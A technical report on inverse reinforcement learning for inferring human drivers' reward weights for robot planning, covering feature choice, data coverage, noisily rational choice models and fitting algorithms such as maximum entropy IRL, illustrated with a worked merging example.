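# Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Estimating Human Reward Parameters in Robot Planning

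## What is estimated, and why a robot needs it

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a set of methods for inferring what a person was trying to achieve from a record of what they did. The record consists of demonstrations, such as the paths of cars on a motorway slip road or the control movements of a helicopter pilot. The result is a reward function, a rule that scores each situation and action, inferred on the assumption that the person was acting to get a high total score. The analyst usually fixes the form of this function in advance and uses IRL to estimate the numbers left open in it, which are called the reward parameters, θ.

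Inverse reinforcement learning is named for reversing reinforcement learning, in which a designer supplies the reward and an algorithm searches for behaviour that earns a lot of it. Roboticists want the inverse because people often find it easier to show good driving than to define it, and because a robot that shares a road or a kitchen with people has to predict what they will do.

### States, rewards and features

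Most work on IRL describes the person's situation as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of someone who makes one decision after another. A state in this model is a description of the world at one moment, complete enough that the past adds nothing to a prediction of the future. What goes into it depends on the job. For software that drives a car through a city, position, orientation and velocity may be enough, as Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook; the designer of a racing car would need the tyres and suspension as well. An action is something the agent can do in a state, such as braking. A transition rule gives the probability of each next state once the agent has acted, and the reward function r(s, a) attaches a number to taking action a in state s. The agent tries to make the expected total large:

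r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less.

A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state. A planner is software that takes a reward function and a model of how the world changes, and searches for the actions with the highest expected total reward. The same planner will produce different behaviour if it is given a different reward function.

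The most common form for the reward is a weighted sum:

r(s, a) = θ₁ φ₁(s, a) + θ₂ φ₂(s, a) + … + θₖ φₖ(s, a)

Each φ is a feature, a measurable quantity such as speed or distance to another car, and each θ is the weight on it. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes an early, well-known application in which researchers recovered an expert helicopter operator's preferences over 24 features. Because the sum is linear, the total reward for a stretch of driving equals the weights times the discounted totals of the features. Two stretches with the same discounted totals therefore get the same score under every θ, even if the driving looks different. Some methods replace the weighted sum with a neural network, which can represent more complex rewards, but a person can't read its weights as trade-offs between features.

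### The inverse problem

Choosing the weights by hand is difficult. Arora and Doshi give the example of a car joining a congested motorway. A designer might award +1 for an action that brings the car's speed closer to that of the neighbouring car near the junction, and −1 for an action that does the opposite. This leaves out the gaps to the cars in front and behind, and each further term adds a weight that the designer has to balance against the rest by trial and error. However, public datasets already contain recordings of real drivers merging.

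In IRL, the analyst knows the states, the actions and the transition rule, and looks for the reward function that best explains a set of recorded demonstrations. Many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, since no action is then worse than any other. "Best explains" therefore needs a definition, and different fitting algorithms use different ones.

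Control engineers studied this problem long before it was called inverse reinforcement learning. In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?* (1964), Kalman posed the inverse problem of optimal control, which is to find every performance index for which a given control law (the engineer's term for a policy) is optimal. He gave a complete analysis for linear systems with one control variable and quadratic losses. Ng and Russell brought the problem into artificial intelligence with *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They wanted to help machines acquire skilled behaviour and to find out what reward a natural system is optimising. Two of their three algorithms require the person's entire policy. The third uses a finite set of observed trajectories, which is normally all a roboticist has.

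Economists independently developed much the same approach. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) trace this work from McFadden's 1973 models of one-off choices to Rust's 1987 models of sequential choices, and show that economics and inverse reinforcement learning now use nearly the same formulas.

### Why not copy the behaviour directly?

One alternative to estimating a reward is behaviour cloning, which trains a policy directly on pairs of states and actions to output the demonstrator's action for each state. It is simple and often works.

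Cloning is weakest in states that the demonstrator never visited. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a robot that must cross a city quickly after watching an expert's routes. A cloned policy may reproduce the expert's right turn at a particular junction, but it is unreliable at junctions the expert never reached. A robot that has inferred a preference for fast roads with few stop signs can apply it anywhere on the map. Cloning also tends to lead the robot into unfamiliar states. A small error puts the robot slightly off the expert's path, where the data are thinner, so the next error tends to be larger. Engineers can counter this drift by asking the expert to label the states that the robot reaches, but the expert must still be available.

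The general argument is that a policy depends on both what someone wants and how the world works, while a reward function describes only what they want. Rawat and Rust cite a 2018 demonstration by Fu and colleagues, who trained a simulated four-legged "ant" to walk by imitation and then disabled two of its legs. The imitated policy failed completely, but a reward function inferred by a method built to separate rewards from dynamics let the ant develop a new, crawling gait.

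This advantage depends on having recovered the right reward. Two reward functions can fit the demonstrations equally well but lead to different behaviour once the dynamics change. If a robot will only face situations like those in the data, cloning may be the better choice, since most IRL algorithms must solve a planning problem repeatedly while fitting θ. But new situations are hard to avoid when a robot is among people, because its own behaviour may be unlike anything the people in the recordings had to react to.

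### Noisily rational choice

If people always took the best action, every other action would have probability zero. Two drivers who did different things in the same state would then defeat the model: short of an exact tie, no θ could explain them both. IRL therefore needs a rule that allows for variation, and the usual one is noisily rational choice, which many papers call Boltzmann rationality. A person who faces several options picks option i with probability

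P(i) = exp(β Rᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(β Rⱼ)

where Rᵢ is the reward of option i and the sum runs over all the options on offer. If an action has later consequences, the expected total reward that follows from it takes the place of Rᵢ. For two options a and b the formula reduces to a statement about log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities:

log [P(a) / P(b)] = β (Rₐ − R_b)

In this model, a person's choices depend only on the difference in reward between the options, and the rationality coefficient β sets how strongly. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains that raising β from zero to infinity moves the model from completely random choices to always optimal ones. A negative β describes someone who favours the worse option.

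The exponential form can be derived in more than one way. *LESS is More* (Bobu et al., 2020) gives a derivation from psychology, based on Luce's choice axiom. The axiom implies that the relative odds of two options do not depend on what else is on offer, so each option's probability is proportional to some positive measure of its desirability. If desirability grows exponentially with reward, the formula follows. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) starts instead from a person who settles for good enough, so that her expected reward falls short of the best available by ε. Many probability distributions over her choices meet that condition. The exponential distribution has the greatest entropy of these, meaning that it builds in no further assumptions, and a smaller ε corresponds to a larger β.

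In the economists' derivation, as Rawat and Rust present it, the person always picks her best option, but the observer cannot see part of her reward. If that hidden part follows a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer tail on one side), her choices match the formula exactly, with β equal to one divided by the scale of the hidden part. A low β may therefore describe either a careless driver or an attentive one who is responding to things the features leave out, since the formula assigns both the same choice probabilities.

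Assuming a different distribution for the hidden part gives a different model of noisy choice, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues for looking at alternatives. But the exponential rule remains the default. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), a paper on training language models from human comparisons, describes it as the standard model and notes that standard approaches hold β fixed.

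### Two uses for one estimate

A robot can take θ as its own objective. In *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2020) aim to extract what human drivers optimise from traffic data and assign it to autonomous vehicles. The experiments in *Driving with Style* (2019) suggest that this can help, since learned reward functions produced a better driving style than ones that experts had tuned by hand. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is a route recommender rather than a robot. Researchers fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

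The other use is prediction, where θ describes somebody else and the robot plans around what that person is likely to do. In an early example, a model fitted by IRL to the routes of Pittsburgh taxi drivers correctly predicted nearly 80 percent of the held-out routes.

Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, separates the two uses by giving the robot and the human their own reward functions, with separate parameters. She observes that a self-driving car shares its passenger's objective but not those of other drivers. If the driver in the next lane hates delay, the car should expect that driver not to make room, but the driver's impatience is no reason for the car to hurry. A bad estimate of the passenger's θ gives a ride the passenger dislikes, while a bad estimate of the other driver's θ leaves the car planning around a gap that may not open.

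Many systems compute a pooled estimate, a single θ fitted to demonstrations from many people. They then rely on the population assumption that one fixed θ describes everyone the robot will meet.

### The merging example

This report's running example is a robot car that may merge ahead of a human driver in the next lane. The driver can either yield or hold her speed.

The example simplifies a situation from real research, in which the driver chooses a whole sequence of controls instead of making one decision. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, used IRL to learn a human reward function and gave it to a car's planner. In their poster on the work, a car that treats the human driver as a moving obstacle plans conservatively and merges behind her, whereas a car that plans with her reward function merges in front, anticipating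 that she will brake. Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018) later reported, in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, that a robot planning with parameters learned offline was more efficient than one that treated the person as a moving obstacle.

If the driver yields, she loses 1 or 2 seconds, depending on the situation, and her reward is −θ_delay × seconds. If she does not yield, the cars come close and her reward is −θ_close. Both weights are positive numbers, and the minus signs turn them into costs. With β = 1, the formula for two options gives

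log-odds of yielding = θ_close − θ_delay × seconds

Suppose, with invented numbers, that θ_close = 3, θ_delay = 1 and β = 1. If yielding delays her by 1 second, the log-odds of yielding are 2 and she yields with probability 0.88. If it delays her by 2 seconds, the log-odds are 1 and the probability is 0.73. A perfectly rational driver with the same θ would yield every time, because both delays carry a smaller penalty than the close pass. If β were 2, the log-odds would double and the probabilities would rise to 0.98 and 0.88.

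IRL reverses the calculation, inferring the reward parameters from observed choices. Recordings might show drivers yielding in 88 percent of the merges that delayed them by 1 second and in 73 percent of those that delayed them by 2. The log-odds of yielding are then 2 and 1. The extra second lowered the log-odds by 1, so θ_delay = 1 and therefore θ_close = 3.

Suppose the car considers a merge that would delay the driver by 3 seconds, a case that was never recorded. A table of past yielding rates has no entry for it, but the car can still use the two weights to calculate log-odds of 3 − 3 = 0, which means she is as likely to yield as not. This assumes that the third second of delay matters to her as much as each of the first two. If her patience runs out after 2 seconds, the predicted probability is too high, and the car could not have learned that from the recordings.

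## Choosing features, demonstrations and a model of human choice

The merging example assumed that the driver cared only about delay and closeness, that she had only two options, and that the recordings included delays of both 1 and 2 seconds. With real traffic, the analyst has to decide what to measure, whom to record and how to model people's choices before fitting anything. No fitting algorithm can recover a preference that these decisions leave out.

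### Features

Most feature sets for driving are similar. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, combined bounds on steering and acceleration, terms that keep the car on the road and near the centre of its lane, quadratic functions of speed, and a Gaussian penalty around every other vehicle. The Gaussian penalty is highest at the other vehicle and falls off smoothly with distance, so the driver has a reason to keep away long before any contact. Many sets also measure control effort. *Probabilistic Prediction of Interactive Driving Behavior via Hierarchical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), for example, penalises acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), on the grounds that drivers prefer to drive efficiently and smoothly. Navigation experiments can use fewer features. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021),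 in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, used a grid with three terms: lava, the goal and a constant penalty for each step.

The form of a feature limits which preferences θ can express. *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Wu and Lv, 2020), a study of motorway traffic, used speed itself as a feature. A positive weight then means that faster is always better, and only comfort and risk limit the driver's speed. Wu and colleagues used the squared difference from the speed limit, which cannot represent a driver who prefers to cruise slightly below it. A speed feature alone would barely distinguish inching forward from stopping, but the 12 features in *Driving with Style* include one for "creeping", which discourages the car from inching forward where it ought to stop.

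Raw weights are misleading because features come in different units. In the merging example, θ_delay was 1 per second and θ_close was 3. If the analyst had measured delay in minutes, the same driver would have had a θ_delay of 60, and delay would seem to matter twenty times as much as a close pass, even though her predicted choices would be the same. Huang's and Wu's groups therefore both divide each feature by its largest value in the dataset, so that a weight shows how much the feature's whole recorded range matters. Scaling also affects the fit, because analysts usually penalize large weights to prevent overfitting. Without scaling, this penalty would fall hardest on features that happen to have small numerical values. However, dividing by the largest value lets a single extreme record set the scale for everyone. The robot must also use the same divisors when it plans, because the weights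 depend on them.

A designer can instead let a neural network find the features. Wu and colleagues compared the two approaches on recordings of cars crossing a roundabout. With hand-chosen features, the predicted paths lay on average 0.21 metres from the real ones, or 0.74 metres on a road layout absent from the training data. With a neural-network method, the average distances were 3.73 and 46.70 metres. However, the training set had only 80 paths, which the researchers suggest may have been too few for a neural network. The methods also differed in ways other than their features.

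*Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process* (2015) reports a case where methods that learned a non-linear reward did better than a weighted sum of hand-chosen features. On its simulated motorway, the driver goes as fast as possible but avoids exceeding twice the traffic speed when a police car is within two car lengths. The value of more speed therefore depends on how close the police are, which a weighted sum of speed and distance cannot express. A designer who knew about the police could have made the weighted sum sufficient by adding a feature for speeding near them.

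The weakness of hand-chosen features is that somebody has to think of them. Samavi, Shkurti and Schoellig, in *Does Unpredictability Influence Driving Behavior?*, suspected that drivers keep further away from cars that behave erratically. They measured this by how badly an off-the-shelf prediction model had just forecast each neighbouring car's motion. Adding the measure to a standard set of lane-change features reduced the error on test data by 5.86 percent on average, with improvements ranging from 1 to 14 percent between datasets. Huang and colleagues got a larger effect from a feature for courtesy, the total braking that a manoeuvre forces on other drivers. When they fitted one set of weights to many drivers, leaving this feature out raised the test error from 2.68 to 3.41 metres. (Their error is the distance, after 5 seconds, between the driver's real position and the closest of the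 model's three most probable paths.)

With a few hundred demonstrations, hand-chosen features seem safer. They also keep θ easy to interpret, which is the reason *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (2022) gives for using a weighted sum.

### Whom to record, and in which situations

Which people to record depends on what θ is for. A car that will adopt θ as its own objective needs demonstrations from drivers whose passengers would be content, but if the car will use θ to predict other drivers, the demonstrations need to come from the kinds of drivers it will meet, including bad ones.

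Many researchers use recordings of whichever drivers passed a particular site. Huang and colleagues used data from real traffic, but only from a 640-metre stretch of US Highway 101 between 7:50 and 8:05 in the morning. Sadigh and colleagues instead recorded people in a driving simulator, where researchers can stage situations that are rare or dangerous on the road. The other cars in their simulator followed precomputed routes and never made room for anyone, so the demonstrations cannot show how people drive when they expect others to give way.

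Selecting which recordings to use can also remove information. To study lane changes, Samavi and colleagues searched for moments when a car's lane label changed and kept the data from 2 seconds before to 5 seconds after. This gives clean examples of lane changes but leaves out drivers who looked at a gap and stayed in their lane, so the fitted weights can't be trusted to predict when people decide against changing lanes.

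The merging example shows why coverage matters. Suppose that every recorded merge delayed the driver by exactly 1 second and that drivers yielded 88 percent of the time. The log-odds of yielding are then 2, so the data determine only the difference θ_close − θ_delay = 2. Weights of 3 and 1, 5 and 3, or 2.5 and 0.5 all fit perfectly. For a merge that delays the driver by 3 seconds, however, these pairs give yielding probabilities of 0.50, 0.02 and 0.73. The software will still return a single pair, but which one it returns depends on the penalty on large weights or the point where the search started.

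Demonstrations can help estimate a feature's weight only if the feature's value differs between the options people could have chosen, because a feature with the same value for every option cancels out of the choice formula. For example, even a thousand recordings of people driving on wet roads don't help estimate the weight on wetness unless some of the drivers could have taken a dry lane.

A related problem is that the data put no upper limit on the collision penalty. Recorded drivers hardly ever crash, while some of the alternatives they turned down would have ended in a crash, so a heavier penalty always fits slightly better. Huang and colleagues fixed the collision weight at −10 by hand and found that this gave better accuracy than learning it.

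When a situation is merely rare in the demonstrations, the analyst can sample it more often. In *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers*, Morales and Ferreri (2026) drew a quarter of their samples from moments when the vehicle was moving slower than 0.6 metres per second. They did this because their drivers were almost always cruising, while the robot would have to start from rest.

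### Equipment limits that look like preferences

The vehicles in that study had a governor, and the recorded speeds cluster at its limit of 1.24 metres per second. If an analyst compared these drivers with hypothetical ones going faster, the fitted reward would make the real drivers appear to dislike higher speeds. Excluding options that the vehicles could not have carried out avoids this error.

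Measurement noise can have a similar effect. When a recorded position jitters from one frame to the next, the driver appears to accelerate and brake repeatedly. A reward fitted to such data could wrongly include a preference for jerky driving. Huang and colleagues found that the jerk values of recorded paths hardly matched those of the smooth computer-generated alternatives they wanted to compare them with. They therefore replaced each recorded path with a smooth curve that had the same starting state and end condition, though this also removes any real jerkiness.

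### What the other cars would have done

To score an option that the driver turned down, the analyst has to decide how the other vehicles would have moved. The simplest way is to replay their recorded motion. Morales and Ferreri did this so that the weights would reflect the drivers' preferences and not errors in a model of the partner. If a model wrongly predicted that the partner would swerve when he in fact went straight, the driver's sensible response to the real partner would look strange, and the fit would distort θ to account for it.

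In a replay, however, the other cars don't react to the driver. If she cuts in, the car behind carries on and hits her where a real one would have braked, so an ordinary lane change looks like a crash. Huang and colleagues tested a compromise in which the other cars follow their recorded paths until the driver gets too close, when a standard car-following model slows them down. With one set of weights for all drivers, pure replay fitted the training data slightly better than the compromise (an error of 2.16 metres against 2.23) but did clearly worse on new scenes (3.17 metres against 2.68). Forecasting the motion of all the other cars instead of using recordings gave 3.16 metres.

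Using a replay also assumes that the driver knew what would happen. If she slowed down in case the driver beside her moved into her lane, and he didn't, she will seem to have slowed for no reason.

### Paths, steps and candidates

Psychologists have documented since the 1970s that people violate the assumptions of rational choice. Ho and Griffiths (2021) explain in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* that engineers use rational models anyway because, once they know what the outcomes are worth to someone, they can derive a prediction for any new situation. With only a list of known biases, they couldn't tell which ones would operate there. Flexible models can be more accurate if there is enough data. In a contest to predict choices between gambles, where models had 90 pairs of gambles to learn from, psychological models tended to predict better than standard machine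 learning. On a later dataset of more than 10,000 pairs, an unconstrained neural network predicted better than every existing psychological theory.

A model of noisily rational choice must also specify the options a person chooses between. If these are whole paths, the sum in the choice formula runs over every path the car could take. There are infinitely many, so the analyst has to approximate the sum. Samavi and colleagues approximate it by assuming that the recorded path is close to the best one in its neighbourhood and estimating the rewards of nearby paths from the slope and curvature of the reward function at the recorded path.

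Another answer is that people choose one step at a time. The formula then compares single actions and scores each by the total reward the person can expect if she takes it now and acts optimally afterward.

The two models can disagree even when all the rewards are the same. *LESS is More* describes a choice between two equally good paths to a goal, one on the left and one on the right, so each has probability 0.5. If two more paths are added on the right, almost identical to the one already there, the whole-path model lowers the probability of going left to 0.25. The step-by-step model still gives 0.5 at the fork, because the extra paths do not make turning right more rewarding.

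Both models assume that people look ahead, which they don't always do. Dragan describes a task in which a robot hands someone an object that they must then put down somewhere else. People may take a mug in whatever way is most comfortable at that moment, even if they have to change their grip to put it on the shelf. A model that uses only the immediate reward of each action fits such people better. A model with full foresight would infer that they did not mind the awkward second grip.

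The third option is to assume that the person picks from a short list. Huang and colleagues combine 11 target speeds, from 5 metres per second below the car's present speed to 5 above it, with staying in lane or moving one lane to either side. This gives at most 33 candidate paths of 5 seconds each, so the sum in the formula is trivial to compute. They argue that drivers do think of a few possible manoeuvres and choose among them. But a driver who brakes for 2 seconds and then accelerates will match none of these candidates well.

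Short lists, like the whole-path model, give too much probability to groups of similar candidates. Wu and colleagues sort their candidates into bins by feature values and resample them so that each bin holds roughly the same number. This made the real paths in their test data more probable under the model in both free driving and merging. The average distance between predicted and real paths fell from 0.26 to 0.21 metres in free driving but did not improve in merging.

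An estimate of θ depends on the list of options used to fit it. Huang and colleagues caution that their reward function only scores candidate paths and may not work as an objective for ordinary reinforcement learning. Freedman and colleagues show that if the list contains options the person never considered, the estimated reward can even be the opposite of what she wants. It therefore seems wise to fit θ with the same candidate generator that the robot's planner will use, as Morales and Ferreri did.

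### Setting the rationality coefficient

In the choice formula, β and θ appear only as a product. A driver with θ_close = 3, θ_delay = 1 and β = 1 yields exactly as often as one with θ_close = 1.5, θ_delay = 0.5 and β = 2, so no set of choices can distinguish them. Wu and colleagues set β to 1 "without loss of generality", and the overall size of θ then determines how consistent the driver is, with larger weights giving more consistent choices.

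This is harmless unless something else determines the size of θ, such as a collision weight fixed at −10 or a penalty on large weights. If the analyst halves β, the weights must be twice as large to explain the same choices, which increases the penalty.

Measuring β separately requires choices whose rewards are already known. A laboratory can arrange this by paying people for points. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) used data of this kind, with noise settings that an earlier study had chosen to match the participants' behaviour. The rewards behind motorway recordings are unknown, so any value of β reported for them is a convention.

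### People who know they are teaching

All of these models assume that the demonstrator pursues only her own reward. That is reasonable for drivers who don't know that anyone will learn from them. Someone who is showing a robot what to do may behave differently, even if she gives no corrections or spoken instructions.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses this as a game in which the human and the robot both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows θ. She acts first while the robot watches, and then the robot acts alone. In the paper's terms, an expert maximises her own reward during the demonstration without considering the robot. A teacher also considers what the robot will infer and how it will then act.

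The main example is a map with two areas of high reward, one higher than the other. The expert goes straight to the higher peak and stays there, so the robot learns where that peak is but little else. The teacher visits both peaks. She earns less reward along the way, but the robot learns the rewards much more accurately, which helps because it will later start from a random place on the map.

In a smaller example, a person wants paperclips and staples, and values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ. She makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ = 0.49. If she acts as an expert, she makes two staples, which are worth 1.02 to her, instead of one of each, worth 1.00. The robot infers that she prefers staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she acts as a teacher, she makes one of each and the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, so she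 gives up 0.02 during the demonstration and gains 4.1 afterwards.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then simulated experts and teachers on the navigation task with 500 randomly drawn values of θ. The robot learned θ more accurately from the teachers than from the experts, and lost less reward when it acted on what it had learned. It lost the least reward when it assumed an intermediate β. With β near zero, the robot treats the demonstration as random and learns nothing. With a very high β, many different values of θ predict the same path, so the teacher cannot show which one is hers.

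The robot in these simulations interpreted every demonstration as an expert's. Knowing that it was being taught might help a robot do better still, but Milli and Dragan examined what happens when a robot wrongly assumes this. In their example, a robot knows that people may walk on the pavement but not whether they may walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, an ordinary walker uses either surface with equal probability, while a teacher always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. The robot sees someone on the pavement. If it started with even odds and assumes an ordinary walker, it now gives a probability of 2/3 that grass is forbidden. If it assumes a teacher, it is certain that grass is forbidden, and it may well be wrong if the person is an ordinary walker.

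They proved that this asymmetry holds in every game where the human and the robot share a payoff. From best to worst, and allowing for ties, the combinations are:

1. a teacher with a robot that assumes teaching
2. a teacher with a robot that assumes ordinary behaviour
3. an ordinary demonstrator with a robot that assumes ordinary behaviour
4. an ordinary demonstrator with a robot that assumes teaching

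The proof compares each combination with the next. The first is at least as good as the second, and the third at least as good as the fourth, because in the first and third the robot responds optimally to the person it is working with. The second is at least as good as the third because a teacher, by definition, does at least as well with the ordinary robot as an ordinary demonstrator does.

Milli and Dragan also tested the ranking on demonstrations from 60 people, who moved through a grid of coloured tiles that were either safe or deducted points. In half the conditions, the teaching ones, participants knew that another person would learn from their route and that they would earn a bonus based on the learner's score. The robot did worst when it assumed teaching and the person was not teaching, as expected from the proof. But even when people were trying to teach, the robot that assumed teaching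 was slightly less accurate than the ordinary one, though the difference was not significant.

Part of the explanation is that the ordinary model fitted 30 percent of the participants in the teaching group better than the teaching model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with the same mixture, the accuracy of the robot that assumed teaching fell to 90 percent, while that of the robot that assumed ordinary behaviour hardly changed. That drop is too small to account for the whole result, so real teachers must also depart from the teaching model in ways that nobody has identified. Until someone does, it is safer to interpret demonstrations as ordinary behaviour, even when the demonstrator has been asked to teach.

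## Computing the estimate from demonstrations

Once the analyst has chosen the features, the recordings and a choice model, an algorithm can search for θ. Researchers have defined a good fit in different ways, and the merging example shows that the estimate depends on the definition. Suppose the recordings contain 200 merges (the numbers are again invented). In 100 of them, yielding would delay the driver by 1 second, and 90 drivers yielded. In the other 100, it would delay the driver by 2 seconds, and 75 yielded.

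### Feature matching

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, relied on the fact that equal feature totals mean equal reward under every θ. A robot whose policy matches the expert's expected totals will therefore do as well as the expert, even if nobody knows the expert's weights. If the totals are instead a distance ε apart, and the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1, the expected rewards differ by at most ε.

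Their algorithm builds up a list of policies:

1. Start with an arbitrary policy and compute its expected feature totals.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy on the list by the largest margin.
3. If that margin is below ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, compute the best policy for those weights, add it to the list and return to step 2.

The designer can then inspect the policies and pick one. Alternatively, the robot can draw one at random at the start of each run, with probabilities that bring its average totals close to the expert's.

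Abbeel and Ng proved that the algorithm always stops and that the number of rounds grows only slightly faster than the number of features. They also derived a sufficient number of demonstrations, but it is very cautious. Their formula gives about 19,000 demonstrations for a 95 percent probability of success with 15 features, a discount factor of 0.99 and a tolerance of 10 percent of the largest possible reward. In their driving simulator, one two-minute demonstration per style was enough to imitate five styles, judged by eye. In one style, the driver hit as many cars as possible, and the algorithm gave collisions a positive weight.

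Abbeel and Ng point out that the guarantee covers the robot's behaviour, not the weights. In the merging example, a driver who always took the best action would respond to a given delay the same way every time. To match the recorded totals, the algorithm has to mix three policies: always yield (used 75 percent of the time), yield only when the delay is 1 second (15 percent) and never yield (10 percent). The first is optimal if θ_close is more than twice θ_delay, the second if it is between one and two times θ_delay, and the third if it is smaller than θ_delay, so no single θ explains the data. The mixture also doesn't determine whether the driver would yield at a delay of 3 seconds, because always yielding is optimal whether θ_close is 2.5 or 10 times θ_delay.

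### Maximum margin

To predict people in new situations, a robot needs one θ, or at least probabilities over several. Maximum-margin methods choose the θ that makes the demonstrations score higher than every alternative by the largest possible margin. Ng and Russell proposed this in 2000. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich refined it in 2006 by requiring a larger margin for alternatives that differ more from the demonstration, as Rawat and Rust explain. A path a few centimetres to one side then has to score only slightly worse than the recorded one, while a path through a hedge has to score much worse.

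Ziebart and colleagues objected in 2010 that this assumes the demonstration clearly beats every alternative, although real demonstrations are noisy and the features always miss something the expert cared about. In the merging data, for example, the 75 drivers who yielded at 2 seconds imply that θ_close exceeds 2 × θ_delay, and the 25 who didn't yield imply the opposite. No θ fits both groups, so the algorithm has to tolerate some violations. If it requires a margin of 1 and penalises each violation in proportion to its size, the best fit is θ_close = 1 and θ_delay = 0. This estimate matches the majority's choice in both situations and implies that drivers don't mind delay at all. The drop from 90 to 75 percent, the only evidence about θ_delay, has no effect on the estimate.

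### Bayesian IRL

Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian IRL (2007) does use that drop. According to Rawat and Rust, it was the first IRL method to score a reward function by how probable it makes the demonstrations under noisily rational choice. The analyst starts with a prior, which gives the probability of each θ before seeing any data, and updates it by Bayes' rule:

P(θ | demonstrations) ∝ P(θ) × P(demonstrations | θ)

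With β = 1, the 200 merges are about 7,400 times as probable under the weights θ_close = 3.3 and θ_delay = 1.1 as under the maximum-margin weights, but only 1.3 times as probable as under the weights θ_close = 3 and θ_delay = 1 from the first version of the example. If the analyst considered (3.3, 1.1) and (3, 1) equally likely before seeing the merges, she should still consider both quite plausible afterward, which a method that returns only one θ doesn't show.

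Ramachandran and Amir showed that Ng and Russell's older maximum-margin estimate is, in Bayesian terms, the most probable θ under a Laplace prior. This prior has a sharp peak at zero, so anyone who uses the method is assuming, perhaps unknowingly, that most features don't matter.

The main drawback of Bayesian IRL is the amount of computing it requires. Except in tiny problems, nobody can calculate the posterior (the updated probabilities) directly, so the software takes a long random walk through possible values of θ, visiting each in proportion to its probability. Every step requires solving a planning problem. Gleave and Toyer (2022) note in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that researchers had so far demonstrated Bayesian IRL only in fairly simple settings, such as small problems with discrete states.

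The original model of choice is also inconsistent, because it assumes that the person chooses noisily now but scores each option as if she will choose perfectly from the next step on. Maximum entropy IRL removes this inconsistency.

### Maximum entropy

Ziebart and colleagues returned to feature matching but changed how to choose among the policies that match. They choose the most random one, because any other would build in a pattern that the data don't require.

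For a single choice, the derivation takes a few lines. The analyst looks for probabilities pᵢ with the greatest entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, subject to two constraints: they must sum to 1, and the average of each feature must equal its observed average. The standard technique gives each constraint a multiplier, a number that measures how strongly the constraint pulls on the solution. Setting the derivative with respect to pᵢ to zero gives

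−log pᵢ − 1 + θ · φᵢ + μ = 0, so pᵢ ∝ exp(θ · φᵢ)

Here θ · φᵢ is the weighted sum of option i's features, and μ is the multiplier that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The multipliers on the features act as reward weights, and the result is the formula for noisily rational choice with β = 1.

For a sequence of choices, the same argument leads to the soft Bellman equations:

Qₜ(s, a) = θ · φ(s, a) + γ E[Vₜ₊₁(s′)]

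Vₜ(s) = log Σₐ exp Qₜ(s, a)

πₜ(a | s) = exp(Qₜ(s, a) − Vₜ(s))

Q is the value of taking action a in state s at time t, V is the value of being in that state, and E averages over the possible next states s′. The logarithm of the sum makes V a "soft" maximum, slightly larger than the largest Q, which an ordinary planner would use. For example, if the two available actions have Q values of 2 and 0, V is 2.13 instead of 2.

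With no discounting, the log-likelihood of the demonstrations is the sum of Q − V over all the recorded choices, plus a constant that doesn't depend on θ. (With discounting, later choices count for less.) Maximising it takes a repeated cycle:

1. In the backward pass, start at the last time step, where Q is just the immediate reward. Work back to the beginning with the soft Bellman equations to get the policy for the current θ.
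2. In the forward pass, start from the recorded initial states and apply the policy and the transition rule one step at a time. This gives the probability of being in each state at each time, and therefore the expected feature totals.
3. Change each weight in proportion to the gradient, which is the observed total of its feature minus the expected total.
4. Repeat until the two totals match.

If people brake less than the model predicts, the weight on braking falls, and the next policy brakes less. With a linear reward, any local maximum of the log-likelihood is also a global maximum. Gleave and Toyer show that a non-linear reward, such as a neural network, can use almost the same gradient, although the entropy argument no longer justifies it. They also note that the derivation makes a small approximation by assuming that the transitions in the demonstrations occur as often as the transition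 rule predicts, which is only roughly true of a small dataset.

The soft value makes the model consistent and also changes its predictions. At the fork from the previous section, with one path on the left and three on the right, it lowers the probability of going left from 0.5 to 0.25, because the three options raise the soft value of turning right. Rawat and Rust count this as an improvement, since equally good paths get equal probabilities. It is an improvement if the three paths are real alternatives, such as three streets, but 0.5 seems more accurate if they are three ways of following the same lane.

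### Luck and beliefs

The 2008 version of maximum entropy IRL assigned each whole path a probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward. When actions have deterministic outcomes, this agrees with the soft Bellman equations. When outcomes are random, the obvious extension is to multiply by the transition probabilities, but this is incorrect because it treats the person as able to choose random outcomes.

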